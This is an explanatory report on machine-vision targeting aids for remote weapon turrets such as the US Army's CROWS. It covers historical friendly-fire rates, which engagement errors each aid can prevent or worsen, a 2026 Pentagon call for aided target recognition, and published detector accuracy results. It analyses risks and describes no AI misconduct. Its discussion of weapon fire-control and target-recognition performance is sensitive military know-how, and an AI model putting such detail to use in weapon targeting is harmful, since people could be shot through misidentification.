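# AI targeting aids in remote weapon turrets and the risk of firing at the wrong target

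## What is a remote weapon turret, and how does wrong-target fire happen?

A remote weapon turret is a gun on a powered mount that an operator aims and fires using cameras and a screen. Armies call it a remote weapon station. It usually sits on the roof of a military vehicle, where a soldier would otherwise stand behind the gun in an open hatch. Machine-vision software can now find, label and follow possible targets on the screen, and armed forces say these aids reduce mistakes.

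Wrong-target fire is a deliberate shot at a person or object that the shooter would not have fired at if they had identified it correctly. The target may be a soldier on the shooter's own side, a civilian, or something harmless such as an abandoned car. Wrong-target fire happened long before remote turrets existed, and most of the evidence on how often and why it happens comes from people without any targeting software. That evidence is the baseline for judging a targeting aid.

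### One engagement, step by step

The US Army's Common Remotely Operated Weapon Station (CROWS) is a widely used turret of this kind. The Army marked the manufacture of its 10,000th CROWS in 2012 (Doell, *Army sees 10,000 CROWS manufactured*). According to the Army's *Equipment Piece of the Week* (2012), a stabilised mount holds the weapon, and the sensors are a daytime video camera, a thermal camera (which makes a picture from heat) and a laser rangefinder. The mount takes machine guns of several sizes or a grenade machine gun. The gunner controls the turret with a joystick from inside the vehicle.

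An engagement is one decision to fire at a target and the firing that follows. *Impact of Uncertain Cues on Combat Identification Judgments* (Bryant and Smith, 2009) describes a four-stage model by Dean and colleagues: detection, classification, identification and action. The US Army teaches its crews a similar drill of detecting, identifying, deciding, engaging and assessing (Schaefer, Brewer and colleagues, 2019, *US Army Wingman Joint Capability Technology Demonstration (JCTD)*).

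A turret crew works in roughly this order. The gunner detects something of possible interest in the camera picture and classifies it as a general kind of thing, such as a person, a lorry or a tank. The next step is to identify it as friendly, hostile or neutral, which soldiers call combat identification. The crew then decides whether the rules of engagement allow a shot and whether the situation calls for one. To aim, the gunner places the crosshairs on the target, the rangefinder measures the distance, and the fire-control software corrects the aim for distance and type of weapon. Finally, the gunner fires.

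In a real engagement, an operator may aim before anyone has finished identifying the target. PEO Soldier, the Army office that supplies soldiers' equipment, describes an example in *CROWS second screen boosts situational awareness for vehicle crews* (2014). Specialist Zachary Cline, on his first combat tour, was operating a CROWS machine gun from the back of an armoured vehicle in Afghanistan when the Taliban ambushed his unit. In the first moments he guided the crosshairs onto what looked like a legitimate target. He then paused and checked with his commander in the front seat, who had the same picture on a second screen. They concluded that the target was no threat, and Cline held his fire. He later said he would probably have made the same decision alone, but might not have.

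An operator quoted by DVIDS, the US military's media service, said that once the crew has identified a target, the computer works out how to place the rounds on it. In this account, the computer helps mainly with aiming. Newer software also helps with the steps before aiming.

CROWS has a human in the loop, meaning that it fires only after a person approves each engagement. So did the more automated system in the Army's Wingman trial of October 2018, in which a crew in one vehicle controlled an armed, unmanned Humvee. Schaefer and colleagues report that the system's software could detect potential targets, follow those the crew selected and keep the gun trained on them. The vehicle commander still authorised each engagement, and the gunner pulled the trigger. Requiring a person's approval doesn't determine what that person can see, what they already believe, or how many seconds they have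 to decide. In the historical cases below, soldiers chose their own targets and fired their own weapons, so a human approved every shot.

### Wrong target, stray round

Wrong identification is one cause of casualties among friends and bystanders. Another is stray fire, in which the shooter aims at the right target but the rounds hit someone or something else. *Who Goes There* (1993), a report from the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, describes an incident in Vietnam that involved both errors. An American artillery unit aimed correctly but used the wrong powder charge, and its stray shells flew too far and landed on another American battery. The second battery then fired at the wrong target when it mistook the shells for enemy fire and shot back with great accuracy. The exchange lasted more than 20 minutes and caused 90 casualties.

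Better fire control reduces stray rounds, but it doesn't stop a gunner from choosing the wrong vehicle, and it makes that mistake more lethal. CROWS also lets its crew program no-fire zones, which can guard against either error if the crew knows in advance where friendly troops or civilians will be.

Official definitions do not always separate misidentification from accidental hits. The US Army's training command defined friendly fire narrowly, requiring that the shooter believe the target is the enemy. The Office of Technology Assessment counted any fire from a friendly weapon that reached friendly troops, except in cases of purely mechanical failure. For civilians, Dean and colleagues coined "neutricide", which covers both people hit by accident and people whom soldiers misidentified and deliberately shot. A count of neutricides therefore cannot show how much harm better identification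 would have prevented.

Laboratory researchers use a cleaner scheme. In *Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification*, Bryant and Smith (2011) sorted each encounter by whether the simulated soldier was a friend or an enemy and by what the shooter did. The table adds neutrals to these two categories.

| | Operator fires | Operator holds fire |
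|---|---|---|
| **Target is hostile** | Hit | Miss |
| **Target is friendly or neutral** | False alarm | Correct rejection |

The hit rate is the share of hostile targets that the operator fires at, calculated as hits / (hits + misses). The false-alarm rate is the share of friendly or neutral targets that the operator fires at, calculated as false alarms / (false alarms + correct rejections). A "hit" here is a correct decision to shoot, whether or not the bullet strikes the target. Bryant and Smith counted any shot within about a metre of a figure as an engagement.

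Neither the hit rate nor the false-alarm rate means much alone. An operator who never fires has a false-alarm rate of zero but fails to protect anyone. The false-alarm rate also differs from the share of engagements that are wrong-target fire. Suppose an operator meets 20 hostile and 80 harmless figures, and fires at 18 of the hostile ones and 4 of the harmless ones. The hit rate is 90 per cent and the false-alarm rate is 5 per cent, yet 4 of the 22 engagements, about 18 per cent, are wrong-target fire. That share also depends on the base rate, which is the proportion of figures encountered that are hostile.

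### How often it happened without aids

Nobody recorded past wars in that form, and historians and army doctors have mostly tried to estimate the share of an army's casualties that its own side caused. For decades military writers repeated a figure of two per cent. In *Friendly Fire*, Colonel David Sa'adah of the Army Surgeon General's Office called that number nonsense and said actual casualty surveys showed rates five, possibly ten times as high. In *Piercing the Fog of War Surrounding Fratricide*, Steinweg, another Army colonel, also compared the accepted rate with individual medical studies and urged the armed forces to acknowledge the size of the problem. For the two World Wars, Bryant and Smith cite estimates of 10 to 15 per cent of all Allied casualties.

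The best evidence comes from a few surveys in which doctors examined wounds, and sometimes bodies, to work out which weapon had caused them. The Office of Technology Assessment collected these results:

| Survey of US casualties | Deaths from friendly fire | Wounded by friendly fire |
|---|---|---|
| New Georgia and Burma, 1943–44 | 13 of 99 (13%) | 36 of 254 (14%) |
| Bougainville, 1944 | 60 of 392 (15%) | 149 of 1,386 (11%) |
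| Bougainville, autopsied deaths only | 22 of 91 (24%) | – |
| Vietnam, autopsied deaths, 1967–68 | 51 of 500 (10%) | – |
| Gulf War, 1991 | 35 of 146 (24%) | 72 of 467 (15%) |

The Second World War and Vietnam rows follow the Army's narrow definition. The Vietnam figure is probably too low, because it counts only wounds from four kinds of weapon that were almost certainly in American or allied hands. On Bougainville, the rate among autopsied deaths was well above the rate for all deaths. The autopsies covered only part of the campaign, so the comparison is rough, but it fits a wider pattern in which closer examination reveals more friendly fire.

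Ordinary records miss friendly fire for several reasons. Casualty forms had no entry for it, and in Vietnam clerks filed such cases under headings like "misadventure". An honest report could end a career. In a night battle it is often impossible to tell who fired which shot. Where physical evidence survives, it can be embarrassing. After fighting off Guadalcanal, the crew of the cruiser *Atlanta* found 19 hits from shells with green dye, the colour used by another American cruiser, the *San Francisco*. Depleted-uranium rounds left a similar trace on vehicles in 1991.

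The Gulf War figures are the most disputed. The 24 per cent figure refers to deaths. *Who Goes There* gives the total of US combat deaths as 148 in one place and 146 in another, but the difference hardly changes the percentage. Friendly fire accounted for 107 of the 613 dead and wounded, which agrees with the 17 per cent of casualties that Garamone reports in *Fixes Touted to Combat Friendly Fire Casualties* (1999). For British forces, Bryant and Smith repeat a figure of nearly 80 per cent from Dean and colleagues, without the counts behind it. Missiles from American A-10 aircraft killed nine British soldiers in their armoured carriers, and this one attack must account for a large part of any British total.

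The friendly-fire percentages don't show whether soldiers in 1991 misidentified targets more often than soldiers in earlier wars. They are calculated by dividing friendly-fire casualties by all casualties, and the Iraqi army inflicted very few. Even if an army shoots at its own side as often as before, the percentage rises when the enemy becomes less dangerous. The Office of Technology Assessment adds that the war was too short for troops to learn from experience, and that the uranium traces made it impossible to deny friendly fire.

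Any of these figures is also hard to apply to a gunner at a turret. The US Army's Center for Army Lessons Learned counted artillery and aircraft as the source of almost three quarters of friendly-fire incidents in earlier twentieth-century wars. Their crews often could not see the people they hit, and many of those incidents were stray fire. The Gulf War had an unusually high share of direct-fire incidents, in which crews shot at vehicles they could see but had misidentified. These incidents are the closer parallel to a remote turret, but they come from only one war.

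These surveys used the bodies and medical records of soldiers and did not count civilians, so they give no rate of wrong-target fire at civilians. This gap matters because civilians are in some ways harder to identify than soldiers. They carry no military markings and cannot answer a recognition signal, and Bryant and Smith point out that recent opponents have often fought among them without uniforms.

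### Why people shoot at the wrong target

Misidentification is sometimes a failure of eyesight, but the trouble often begins before anyone looks through a sight. Army researchers sorted 58 direct-fire incidents from the Second World War, Korea and Vietnam by main cause, and the Office of Technology Assessment reproduces the result: 45 per cent came from poor coordination between units, 26 per cent from misidentification of the target, 19 per cent from inexperience and 10 per cent from unknown factors. These categories overlap. A gunner who has lost his bearings may point his weapon at friendly troops, but he will not fire unless he also fails to recognise them, so most such incidents are wrong-target fire whatever their main cause.

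Mock battles show a similar pattern. At the Army's National Training Center in California, lasers replace guns and computers log every shot. A RAND study of 83 battalion-sized exercises there found 18 cases of friendly fire. In half of them, the shooter could have avoided the error by knowing where a neighbouring unit was, since the victim was in a friendly formation with no enemy nearby. In another third, the shooter would have needed to know the position of a single isolated vehicle. In the remaining sixth, friend and enemy were close together, and only a device that recognised the individual vehicle would have been certain to help. Eighteen cases is a small sample, and soldiers may behave differently when no lives are at risk.

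Long weapon range increases the risk of hitting the wrong target. Major Bill McKean, who managed a US programme on combat identification, told Garamone that American weapons could kill at a greater distance than their users could tell friend from foe. Sensors also add to the risk by letting crews detect things they cannot yet identify. Dust, smoke and darkness reduce the distance at which a crew can identify a target, but not the range of the gun. In 1991, coalition vehicles carried fluorescent orange panels so that their own side would recognise them, but dust and smoke often hid the panels.

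When people have poor information about a target, they fill the gaps with what they expect. During the Battle of Cape Esperance in October 1942, the American destroyer *Duncan* charged ahead of its group in the dark and opened fire on a Japanese cruiser at close range. Crews on the American cruisers saw gun flashes near ships they knew to be Japanese, assumed the flashes were also Japanese, and shelled the *Duncan*. Incoming fire is especially convincing but unreliable evidence that the shooter is an enemy. On Guam in August 1944, two American battalions each fired a few mortar rounds to calibrate their weapons, and the rounds fell near the other battalion. Each concluded that the Japanese were attacking. The fighting grew to include small arms and tanks, and the mistake was discovered partly because both battalions asked the same artillery unit to shell the other.

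Confusing appearances do not necessarily lead to more wrong shots. In a 2009 experiment, Bryant and Smith had volunteers shoot at enemies and spare friends in a computer simulation, and in some rounds made the look or behaviour of one side less predictable. This changed the share of enemies the volunteers shot, but not the share of friends. The volunteers seem to have adjusted their general readiness to fire, and became markedly more cautious when the friends looked odd.

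A shooter can also recognise a friend and fire anyway, because the finger is already moving. Wilson, Head and Helton tested this in *Friendly Fire in a Simulated Firearms Task* (2013) with 13 adults who had little experience of firearms. A research assistant, armed and masked, stepped into a doorway every four seconds for about a second and a half, wearing a cap backwards to represent an enemy or forwards to represent a friend. Enemies made up 89 per cent of the appearances in one session and 11 per cent in the other.

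Participants shot at 33 per cent of the friends when nearly every figure was hostile, but at 1 per cent when few were. That works out to each person shooting six or seven of about 20 friends in the session full of enemies, and one or two of roughly 160 in the other. The people, caps and doorway were the same in both sessions, so the friends were no harder to recognise, but the habit of firing was different. Participants were also faster in the session full of enemies, and those who reacted fastest made the most wrong shots. Wilson and colleagues caution that the results may not fully apply to battlefields, because their participants were not trained soldiers and the consequences of a wrong shot were nothing like those in combat. Still, a sharper picture would not obviously prevent this kind of error.

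According to the Office of Technology Assessment, many wrong-target incidents in the Gulf War happened when a crew fired quickly even though it was in no immediate danger and could have taken more time.

### What changes when the gunner moves inside

A remote turret changes several of these conditions, some for the better. DOT&E's *CROWS*, from the Pentagon's operational test office, summarises the most direct comparison, a test at Fort Carson, Colorado, in late 2009. One group of military police used CROWS and another used guns in open turrets with armoured shields. The remote gunners were better protected, could detect and engage targets at long range, and shot more accurately on the move. But they struggled to notice enemies close to the vehicle and to keep track of their surroundings, and they took longer to work out where fire was coming from, because they lacked the sights and sounds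 that a gunner in the open has.

The daytime camera covered 47 degrees and the thermal camera only 10, whereas a soldier in a hatch can turn his or her head to look around. The narrow view affects identification as well as detection. Half of the mock-battle errors involved a vehicle in the middle of a friendly formation. A gunner who has zoomed in on one vehicle may see it in fine detail but miss the formation around it, which was the better clue to its identity.

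A flat picture also gives a weaker sense of depth. The laser measures distance only to the point it is aimed at. In the Wingman trial, crews asked for contour lines and a visible scale on their map to help them judge heights and distances, and the gunner asked for a second, wide-angle camera for looking around between engagements. Schaefer and colleagues also logged video that froze, broke into pixels or blurred at full zoom. Wingman used a different turret from CROWS, on a vehicle the crew controlled remotely, so a gunner sitting beneath the gun might not have the same problems.

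But the operator also gains a daytime camera with 27-power magnification and a thermal camera that works in the dark. Magnification makes distant targets easier to see. Thermal imaging helps more with finding targets than with identifying them, since it does not show the colour of a uniform. Other people can also look at the screen. In Cline's vehicle, a more experienced soldier could look at the same image before anyone fired.

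A gunner under armour also runs less risk by waiting, and so may have more time to look. This is plausible, but Cline's pause is only one example, and it comes from the office that supplies the equipment. The Gulf War crews who fired too soon also had time to look but did not use it. The 2009 test might have measured the effect, but DOT&E's summary gives no count of shots at friendly or neutral targets for either group. The Army tested a later version with improved sights on its Stryker armoured vehicles in 2021. DOT&E's *Stryker Family of Vehicles (FoV)* mentions several shortfalls in effectiveness without naming them. Inside Defense, a trade publication, reported that the military would not release the details, and a year later DOT&E wrote that the Army had not yet verified the fixes by testing.

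## Which errors is each kind of targeting aid meant to prevent?

CROWS had automatic aids well before the current interest in machine vision. In 2012, the Army's *Equipment Piece of the Week* listed automatic target tracking, automatic aiming ahead of a moving target, and no-fire zones. These functions help the gunner hit or spare a particular spot, but they don't identify what is there. Aided target recognition, the newer kind of aid, is software that finds and labels possible targets in sensor images and leaves the decision to a human. An aid that improves one step of an engagement does not correct mistakes made at other steps, and it can make their consequences worse.

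### Stabilisation and ballistic correction

Stabilisation steadies the camera and the gun, which both shake on a moving vehicle. *CROWS Low-Profile*, a product page from Kongsberg, which makes CROWS, describes a clear view of the target that stays steady however the weapon moves. Ballistic correction adjusts the aim for distance and for the target's movement. The operator sees crosshairs on a still picture and doesn't have to guess how far ahead of a moving lorry to aim.

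Both functions are meant to prevent stray fire by improving aim. In April 2026, the Army tested new fire-control software on a CROWS by shooting at drones from a moving vehicle. Barth (2026) says in *Armaments Center's new automated fire control proves ability to defeat drones* that the mature software will be more accurate and need fewer rounds for each drone. This would also reduce the danger to people on the ground from rounds that miss. A steady picture may also help a little with identification, since shaking blurs detail. Ballistic correction doesn't help with identification, because it improves accuracy against any target, including the wrong one.

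The Office of Technology Assessment observed in 1993 that effective modern weapons make identification mistakes deadly. A simple sum shows how this trades off against stray fire. Let q be the share of engagements in which the operator has misidentified the target, p the chance that the fire strikes whatever the operator aims at, and s the chance that a miss at a real enemy injures a friend or bystander. The expected number of harmful errors per engagement is then

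q × p + (1 − q) × (1 − p) × s

The first term is hits on misidentified targets, and the second is stray fire. Suppose a crew fights 100 engagements and misidentifies the target in 10 of them, and new fire control raises p, the chance of hitting whatever the crew aims at, from 50 to 90 per cent. The crew now strikes 81 enemies instead of 45, as intended, but also strikes 9 misidentified targets instead of 5. Misses at real enemies fall from 45 to 9.

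The surroundings determine whether total harm rises or falls. In a crowded street where one miss in three injures a bystander, stray-fire injuries fall from 15 to 3 and the total falls from 20 to 12. On empty ground, where misses injure nobody, the total rises from 5 to 9. The two effects cancel out when s, the share of misses that injure a bystander, equals q / (1 − q), which here is one in nine. These numbers are invented, and the calculation ignores misses at misidentified targets, which can also injure people nearby. But a crew whose aim improves also needs better identification, because it will hit more of the targets it misidentifies.

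Accurate first shots also remove a chance to reconsider. A gunner whose first burst misses may notice something in the next second that changes his mind, such as a marking on the vehicle or people running out with their hands up. *Equipment Piece of the Week* lists first-burst hits among the purposes of CROWS. A committee of the US National Academies argued that soldiers in cities need precise weapons to limit harm to civilians, but an enemy who can fake the signs of identity undermines that precision.

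### Automatic tracking

With automatic tracking, the operator selects something on the screen and the software keeps a box or crosshair on it as it moves, without any movement of the joystick. Kongsberg (2026) lists this among the functions of CROWS.

Tracking takes over part of the aiming, so it mainly prevents stray fire. It could also prevent one kind of wrong-target fire. A gunner who follows a lorry by hand may lose it behind a building, mistake a similar lorry on the far side for it and shoot. A tracker that stays on the right lorry prevents this mistake.

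A tracker can cause the same mix-up, though, if two people cross paths and the box moves from one to the other. It may also keep the box on the screen after losing the target. Tweedell's slides from the Army Research Laboratory, *Human Agent Interactions for Intelligent Weapons Systems*, show trackers that hold the box at the target's last known position. The slides concern rifles and other small arms, but the same risk would apply on a turret screen, where the box may mark a place that the target has left and someone else has entered.

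Tracking can also continue after a target stops being a threat. Once the gunner has identified a man as hostile, the tracking box stays on him even if he drops his rifle. A gunner tracking by hand has to keep watching the target, while one using automatic tracking can look around. Looking around may reveal that a targeted vehicle belongs to a friendly formation, but it may also mean that nobody sees a man surrender.

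### Detection cues

A detection cue is a mark on the screen, usually a box, around something the software has picked out as a possible target. It is meant to prevent a miss at the first step of the engagement, when the operator fails to notice an enemy. The Fort Carson comparison found that remote gunners have particular trouble with noticing enemies. CROWS can already sweep its sensors across a chosen sector automatically, but without cues the gunner still has to spot whatever comes into view.

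It is hard for anyone to stay attentive during a long search with few targets. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* describes operators who look for threats in sonar images of the seabed. They examine vast amounts of data and may get through a whole set without encountering a threat. A gunner on guard duty is in a similar position, and a cue could direct his attention to the right part of the picture.

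Cues affect wrong-target fire less directly. Earlier detection gives the crew more time to identify the target, provided they use it. But cues may also draw the gunner's attention to more harmless things. At a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, a gunner who considers 160 harmless figures instead of 80 fires at 8 instead of 4, even though his judgement is no worse.

His judgement may get worse as well. A box singles out one figure in a crowd, and he can easily take that as evidence against the person inside it. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* reports a laboratory experiment in which people searched images for signs of cancer while software marked suspect areas. They raised more false alarms when the software marked the wrong thing than when it marked nothing. They raised fewer false alarms with an interactive version of the aid than when the marks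 appeared automatically. Nobody in that experiment was in danger or held a weapon, so it can't show how large the effect would be at a turret.

Cues could also increase misses. If the software usually marks enemies, the gunner may stop searching unmarked parts of the screen.

### Class labels and confidence values

A class label adds a word to the box, such as "person", "truck" or "drone". Many systems also display a confidence value, often between 0 and 1. Labels affect the second step, classification, and could stop a gunner from mistaking a tractor for an armoured vehicle or a bird for a drone.

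Classifying a target by type doesn't identify which side it belongs to. The Office of Technology Assessment warned that recognising a weapon by its type becomes less useful when enemies and allies may own the same hardware. Even if a label gives the exact model of a tank, the crew can't tell from it whose tank it is. The problem is worse with people, because "armed person" would be a correct label for any man with a rifle, whether he is an enemy, an allied soldier, a policeman or a farmer guarding his animals.

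Operators can easily misread the confidence value. A figure of 0.9 beside "truck" indicates how strongly the software favours that label over the others it has learned, not the chance that the truck is hostile. It may not even mean a 90 per cent chance that the object is a truck, because that depends on how the software performs on similar scenes. Tweedell describes current recognition aids for small arms as brittle because they can fail in situations outside their training, or when an opponent changes appearance or tactics. A low value can still usefully prompt the operator to look again, but a high one may discourage a second look.

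Some displays go further and highlight a target as a threat. This label combines classification with identification, and the operator may take it to mean that the person is hostile. Unless the software has information beyond the picture, the label is based only on appearance and movement, which can't establish which side someone is on.

### Friend-identification aids

A friend-identification aid directly changes the identification step. One type sends a signal to the target and waits for an answer from friendly equipment. Air forces have used these systems since the Second World War, but the Office of Technology Assessment found in 1993 that armies were only then developing them for land vehicles. The other type displays the reported positions of friendly units, usually on a map.

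The answering type could prevent fire at a friendly vehicle that carries the device, because the operator gets a reply identifying it as a friend. The operator learns much less from silence, since the target could be an enemy, a civilian, an ally without the device, or a friend whose device has broken. The Office of Technology Assessment therefore described such systems as sorting targets into friends and unknowns, and expected that most shooters would hesitate to treat silence as a reason to fire. Crews who get used to receiving replies from friends might hesitate less, which would put everyone without the device in more danger. That could include allies, since an army may consider the technology too secret to share with a new partner.

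Position reports are meant to prevent errors caused by poor coordination between units. A gunner who knows that a friendly platoon is behind the next ridge has reason to doubt that a target there is an enemy. However, the position on the map may be out of date, and someone still has to match it to a shape in the sights. Like the answering signal, position reports do not help the gunner recognize civilians.

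Crews may now also shoot down their own side's drones. *Counter-UAS & Counter UxS*, Portfolio Acquisition Executive Marine Corps' list of technologies that the US Marines want, includes friend-or-foe identification to protect their own unmanned systems. Labeling a target "drone" would not show which side it belongs to.

### Software that withholds or times the shot

The no-fire zones on CROWS are the simplest case of software that withholds a shot. They apply whatever the gunner sees on the screen, and they act at the last step, firing. They could stop a shot that the gunner has already decided on, including one fired out of habit before he recognizes that the figure is a friend. None of the other aids discussed so far would reliably prevent that error, because they all act on what the operator sees or where the gun points.

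However, a zone protects whoever is inside it, so a medic who walks out loses the protection and an enemy who walks in gains it. Software could instead withhold fire from anything it recognises as friendly or civilian, but that protection is only as good as the recognition, and an opponent has an incentive to imitate whatever the software will not fire at.

Withholding fire sometimes means failing to shoot an enemy. The Office of Technology Assessment sketched this tradeoff as two curves, without numbers. As precautions become stricter, losses to friendly fire fall and losses to the enemy rise, and total losses are lowest somewhere in between. The office concluded that an army that tried to eliminate friendly fire altogether might lose more soldiers overall. The curves leave out civilians, whose safety would justify stricter precautions than a count of soldiers alone.

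Software that times the shot has a different purpose. After the operator decides to fire, the software releases the shot only when the aim is good enough. Tweedell's slides outline a study of this idea for small arms, including the trade-off between how exact the aim must be and how well the shooter performs. In one mock-up the crosshair is green when the shot would strike the centre of the target and red when it would miss.

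Timing the shot reduces stray fire but doesn't affect who the target is. It could also introduce a mistake, since an operator under stress may think green means the target is a proper one, when it means only that the round will hit. Timing also adds a delay between the decision and the shot. If the delay is long enough to notice and the operator can cancel, he has another chance to change his mind. Otherwise the turret fires on a judgement that may already be out of date.

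### When the operator only confirms

These functions can be combined. In the most automated arrangement that still has a human in the loop, the machine finds a target, labels it, aims the gun and keeps it on the target. The operator only decides whether to approve the shot.

*Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* describes a range of automation levels. At low levels, the machine makes suggestions or narrows down the options. At high levels, it has more control over decisions and actions and need not tell the human what it is doing. Confirm-only operation falls between the two, because the machine first chooses what the operator looks at but may not fire without approval.

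The arrangement could prevent delay, missed detections and poor aim, all of which matter when several fast targets arrive together. It could also prevent wrong-target fire if the operator uses the time saved to examine the target. But it makes the operator depend on the machine's earlier choices. Specialist Cline in Afghanistan had at least put the crosshairs on his target himself. An operator who only confirms starts with the gun already on the target and an image that the software has selected, perhaps zoomed in so far that the surroundings are out of view. He may also be prone to automation bias, accepting a machine's output without giving due weight to contrary evidence.

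"Human in the loop" covers this operator as well as a gunner who searches, identifies and aims for himself.

| Aid | Step it changes | Error it could prevent | Error it leaves untouched or could add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stabilisation and ballistic correction | Aiming | Stray fire | Leaves misidentification; makes a misidentified target likelier to be hit |
| Automatic tracking | Aiming | Stray fire; losing one target and picking up another | Box may jump to someone else, or outlast the reason for firing |
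| Detection cues | Detection | Failing to notice an enemy | Wrong cues draw suspicion to harmless people; unmarked enemies may escape notice |
| Class labels and confidence values | Classification | Mistaking one kind of object for another | Leaves open whose side the target is on; a high value may pass for proof |
| Answering signal | Identification | Fire at friends who carry the device | Leaves civilians and unequipped allies as unknowns |
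| Reported positions | Identification | Fire at friends in an unexpected place | Leaves civilians; old reports mislead |
| No-fire zones and other withheld shots | Firing | Fire at protected places or recognised friends | Enemies inside the protection escape; people outside it gain nothing |
| Timed shot | Firing | Stray fire | Leaves misidentification; the decision may be out of date |
| Machine prepares, operator confirms | Everything before the decision | Delay, missed enemies, poor aim | Passes on the machine's errors to an operator who has seen less |

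### The 2026 call for recognition aids on CROWS

In the spring of 2026 the Pentagon asked companies to supply aided target recognition for CROWS. The request is the first part of *CUAS Close-In Kinetic Defeat Enhancement*, a call for proposals from the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the armed forces. The call closed on 15 May. "CUAS" refers to defence against unmanned aircraft.

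The Defense Innovation Unit mainly wants to speed up engagements, primarily against drones and secondarily against vehicles and people. It also wants better discrimination between targets to limit collateral damage, as few false positives as possible, and less work for the operator. The system must have a human in the loop, and the turret must work as before if the recognition software fails. Any proposal that breaches the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI faces immediate disqualification. *Pentagon turns to AI targeting to help troops shoot drones* (Military Times, 2026) gives a bird as an example of a non-threat that the software should recognise.

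Speed is a reasonable priority against drones. The call sets a detection range of about 600 metres, a minimum engagement range of about 100 metres, and a target speed of around 30 metres a second. A drone flying straight at the turret at that speed would cover the 500 metres between the two ranges in about 17 seconds, during which the crew has to notice it, identify it, approve the engagement and fire. If software detects the drone sooner, the crew has more of those 17 seconds to identify it.

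A crew does not have to spend the time that way, and the call instead measures success by how much sooner the engagement happens. This may not matter much for birds, since firing at one by mistake mostly wastes ammunition, although the rounds could do harm where they land. It matters a great deal for people, because the same recognition aid may eventually mark human figures, and a crew that has learned to approve drone alerts within seconds could approve those just as quickly.

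Suppliers are asked to minimise false positives, but the public text sets no limit on how often the software may label a harmless object as a threat or a friendly vehicle as an enemy. It also sets no limit on wrong shots by the operator and the machine together, which is the number that matters most to anyone who could be shot. Demonstrations are to end with a live-fire test of how well the system tracks its targets, but a system can pass that test while tracking the wrong object. The unit may set limits on misidentification in its contracts or check for it in earlier demonstrations, but suppliers would not learn that from the call.

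No award or test under the call appears to have become public by late October 2026, but work on related equipment has continued. Felstead (2026), in *Kongsberg proliferates C-UAS capabilities with RWS upgrades*, quotes a Kongsberg vice president as saying that a CROWS with new software, mounted on an Abrams tank, had successfully targeted a drone with a machine gun earlier in the year. The vice president described a single engagement and gave no count of failures or mistaken targets. Kongsberg has supplied about 17,000 of these turrets to the US Army and hopes to sell upgrades for them.

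The Army has also tried aided target recognition with an operational unit, but on drones rather than turrets, according to ExecutiveGov's *Army C5ISR Center Tests Aided Target Recognition for Drones*, which gives no error rates. The Pentagon is testing a separate anti-drone turret called Edda. In Shephard's *US military tests AI-powered CUAS turret against drone swarms*, its maker said it had completed many tests but could not disclose further details. In October the Army awarded ten companies contracts worth $4.15 billion for defences against drones. TechRadar's *Cheap drones caused costly damage during the Iran war* reports that these include robotic weapon stations. The contracts belong to a different programme, Domestic Shield, which protects military sites and critical infrastructure inside the United States, where most people and aircraft near a turret will be harmless.

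## How reliably can machine vision recognise a target?

The error rate of recognition software for CROWS depends on how cautiously the software is set, where the camera points, and how closely the scene resembles its training images. A supplier could therefore truthfully quote very different error rates for the same product.

### How a detector produces its boxes

An object detector is software that searches an image for kinds of object it has learned. To train one, people draw a rectangle around each object in a large set of images and label it. A computer then adjusts the detector's internal numbers until its rectangles and labels come close to the human ones.

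Karlson, Ban and colleagues (2024) describe in *Analyzing Errors in Controlled Turret System Given Target Location Input* how a trained detector processes a new image. The detector passes the image through layers of filters that pick out telling patterns of pixels. It uses those patterns to calculate where objects are likely to be and which learned class best fits each one. It then outputs a list of detections, each with a box, a class label and a confidence value.

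Many of the boxes a detector draws are doubtful, so someone has to set a confidence threshold, and the operator sees only the boxes that score above it. Raising the threshold removes false detections, such as birds and chimneys, but also real targets that are faint or far away, and lowering it brings both back. Reducing both errors at once requires a better detector or a better picture.

Engineers describe this trade-off with two measures:

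precision = correct boxes / all boxes

recall = correct boxes / all real targets

Suppose a recording contains 20 drones and some birds. At a low threshold the software draws 25 boxes, 18 around drones and 7 around birds. Its precision is 18/25, or 72 per cent, and its recall is 18/20, or 90 per cent. At a higher threshold it draws 13 boxes, 12 of them around drones. Precision rises to 92 per cent and recall falls to 60 per cent. The gunner now sees only one false box but gets no warning of the other eight drones.

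Recall corresponds to an operator's hit rate. Precision is harder to compare with the operator's figures because it depends on how many harmless objects are in view. With ten times as many birds in the sky, the same detector at its low threshold would mark about 70 of them as drones. Its precision would drop to about 20 per cent, even though it would be no worse at telling a bird from a drone.

Real detectors show the same trade-off. In *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?*, Lenhard, Kels and Koch (2026) of the German Aerospace Center trained seven versions of a common detector to find drones in thermal images. The version that missed the fewest drones still missed 42 per cent, and 37 per cent of its detections were false. Another missed 54 per cent, but only 3 per cent of its detections were false. Lenhard and colleagues think the first version was more permissive rather than better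 overall.

### Results for people and vehicles

In one of the more demanding recent tests, a group of European research institutes and arms companies, including Kongsberg, tried publicly available detectors on 3,316 video frames of people and vehicles (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026, *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*). The partners had filmed these at a military site in France and a testing facility in Norway, sometimes in snow or rain, with some targets partly behind trees. The footage was not public, so the detectors could not have been trained on it. The best detector scored an average precision of 29 per cent.

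Average precision combines precision and recall across all thresholds, and reaches 100 per cent only if the detector finds every target before it draws any false box. A score of 29 per cent is poor, but it is not the percentage of boxes that were right. A box also counts as wrong if it overlaps too little with the one a human drew. Some detectors scored lower because their box left out a tank's gun barrel, which would hardly matter to a gunner.

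The detectors did much better on objects that appeared larger in the image. On a stricter score, which counts only boxes that fit closely around the object, the best result was 59 per cent for objects more than about 96 pixels across and 8 per cent for objects less than 32 pixels across. The detectors did best with people who filled a large part of the image. Liezenga and colleagues sorted their results by size in pixels rather than distance, which suits a turret because a gunner can zoom in to make a distant target appear larger. However, zooming in also narrows the view, so the software can search less of the surroundings.

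None of these detectors had been trained on military images, and the researchers concluded that such training is still crucial. The detectors' scores are therefore a poor guide to what a purpose-built system could do. Extra training on civilian drone images made the detectors better at views from the air but worse at views from the ground, which a vehicle's turret would have.

A detector trained on the vehicles it must recognise can score almost perfectly, but its score can drop sharply at distances missing from its training. In *YOLOatr*, Safdar, Akram and colleagues (2025) adapted an older detector to recognise four vehicles in thermal video that the US Army had recorded in a desert by day and night. They trained it on vehicles 1 to 2.5 kilometres away, and it scored 99.6 per cent at those distances but 37.7 per cent at 3 kilometres.

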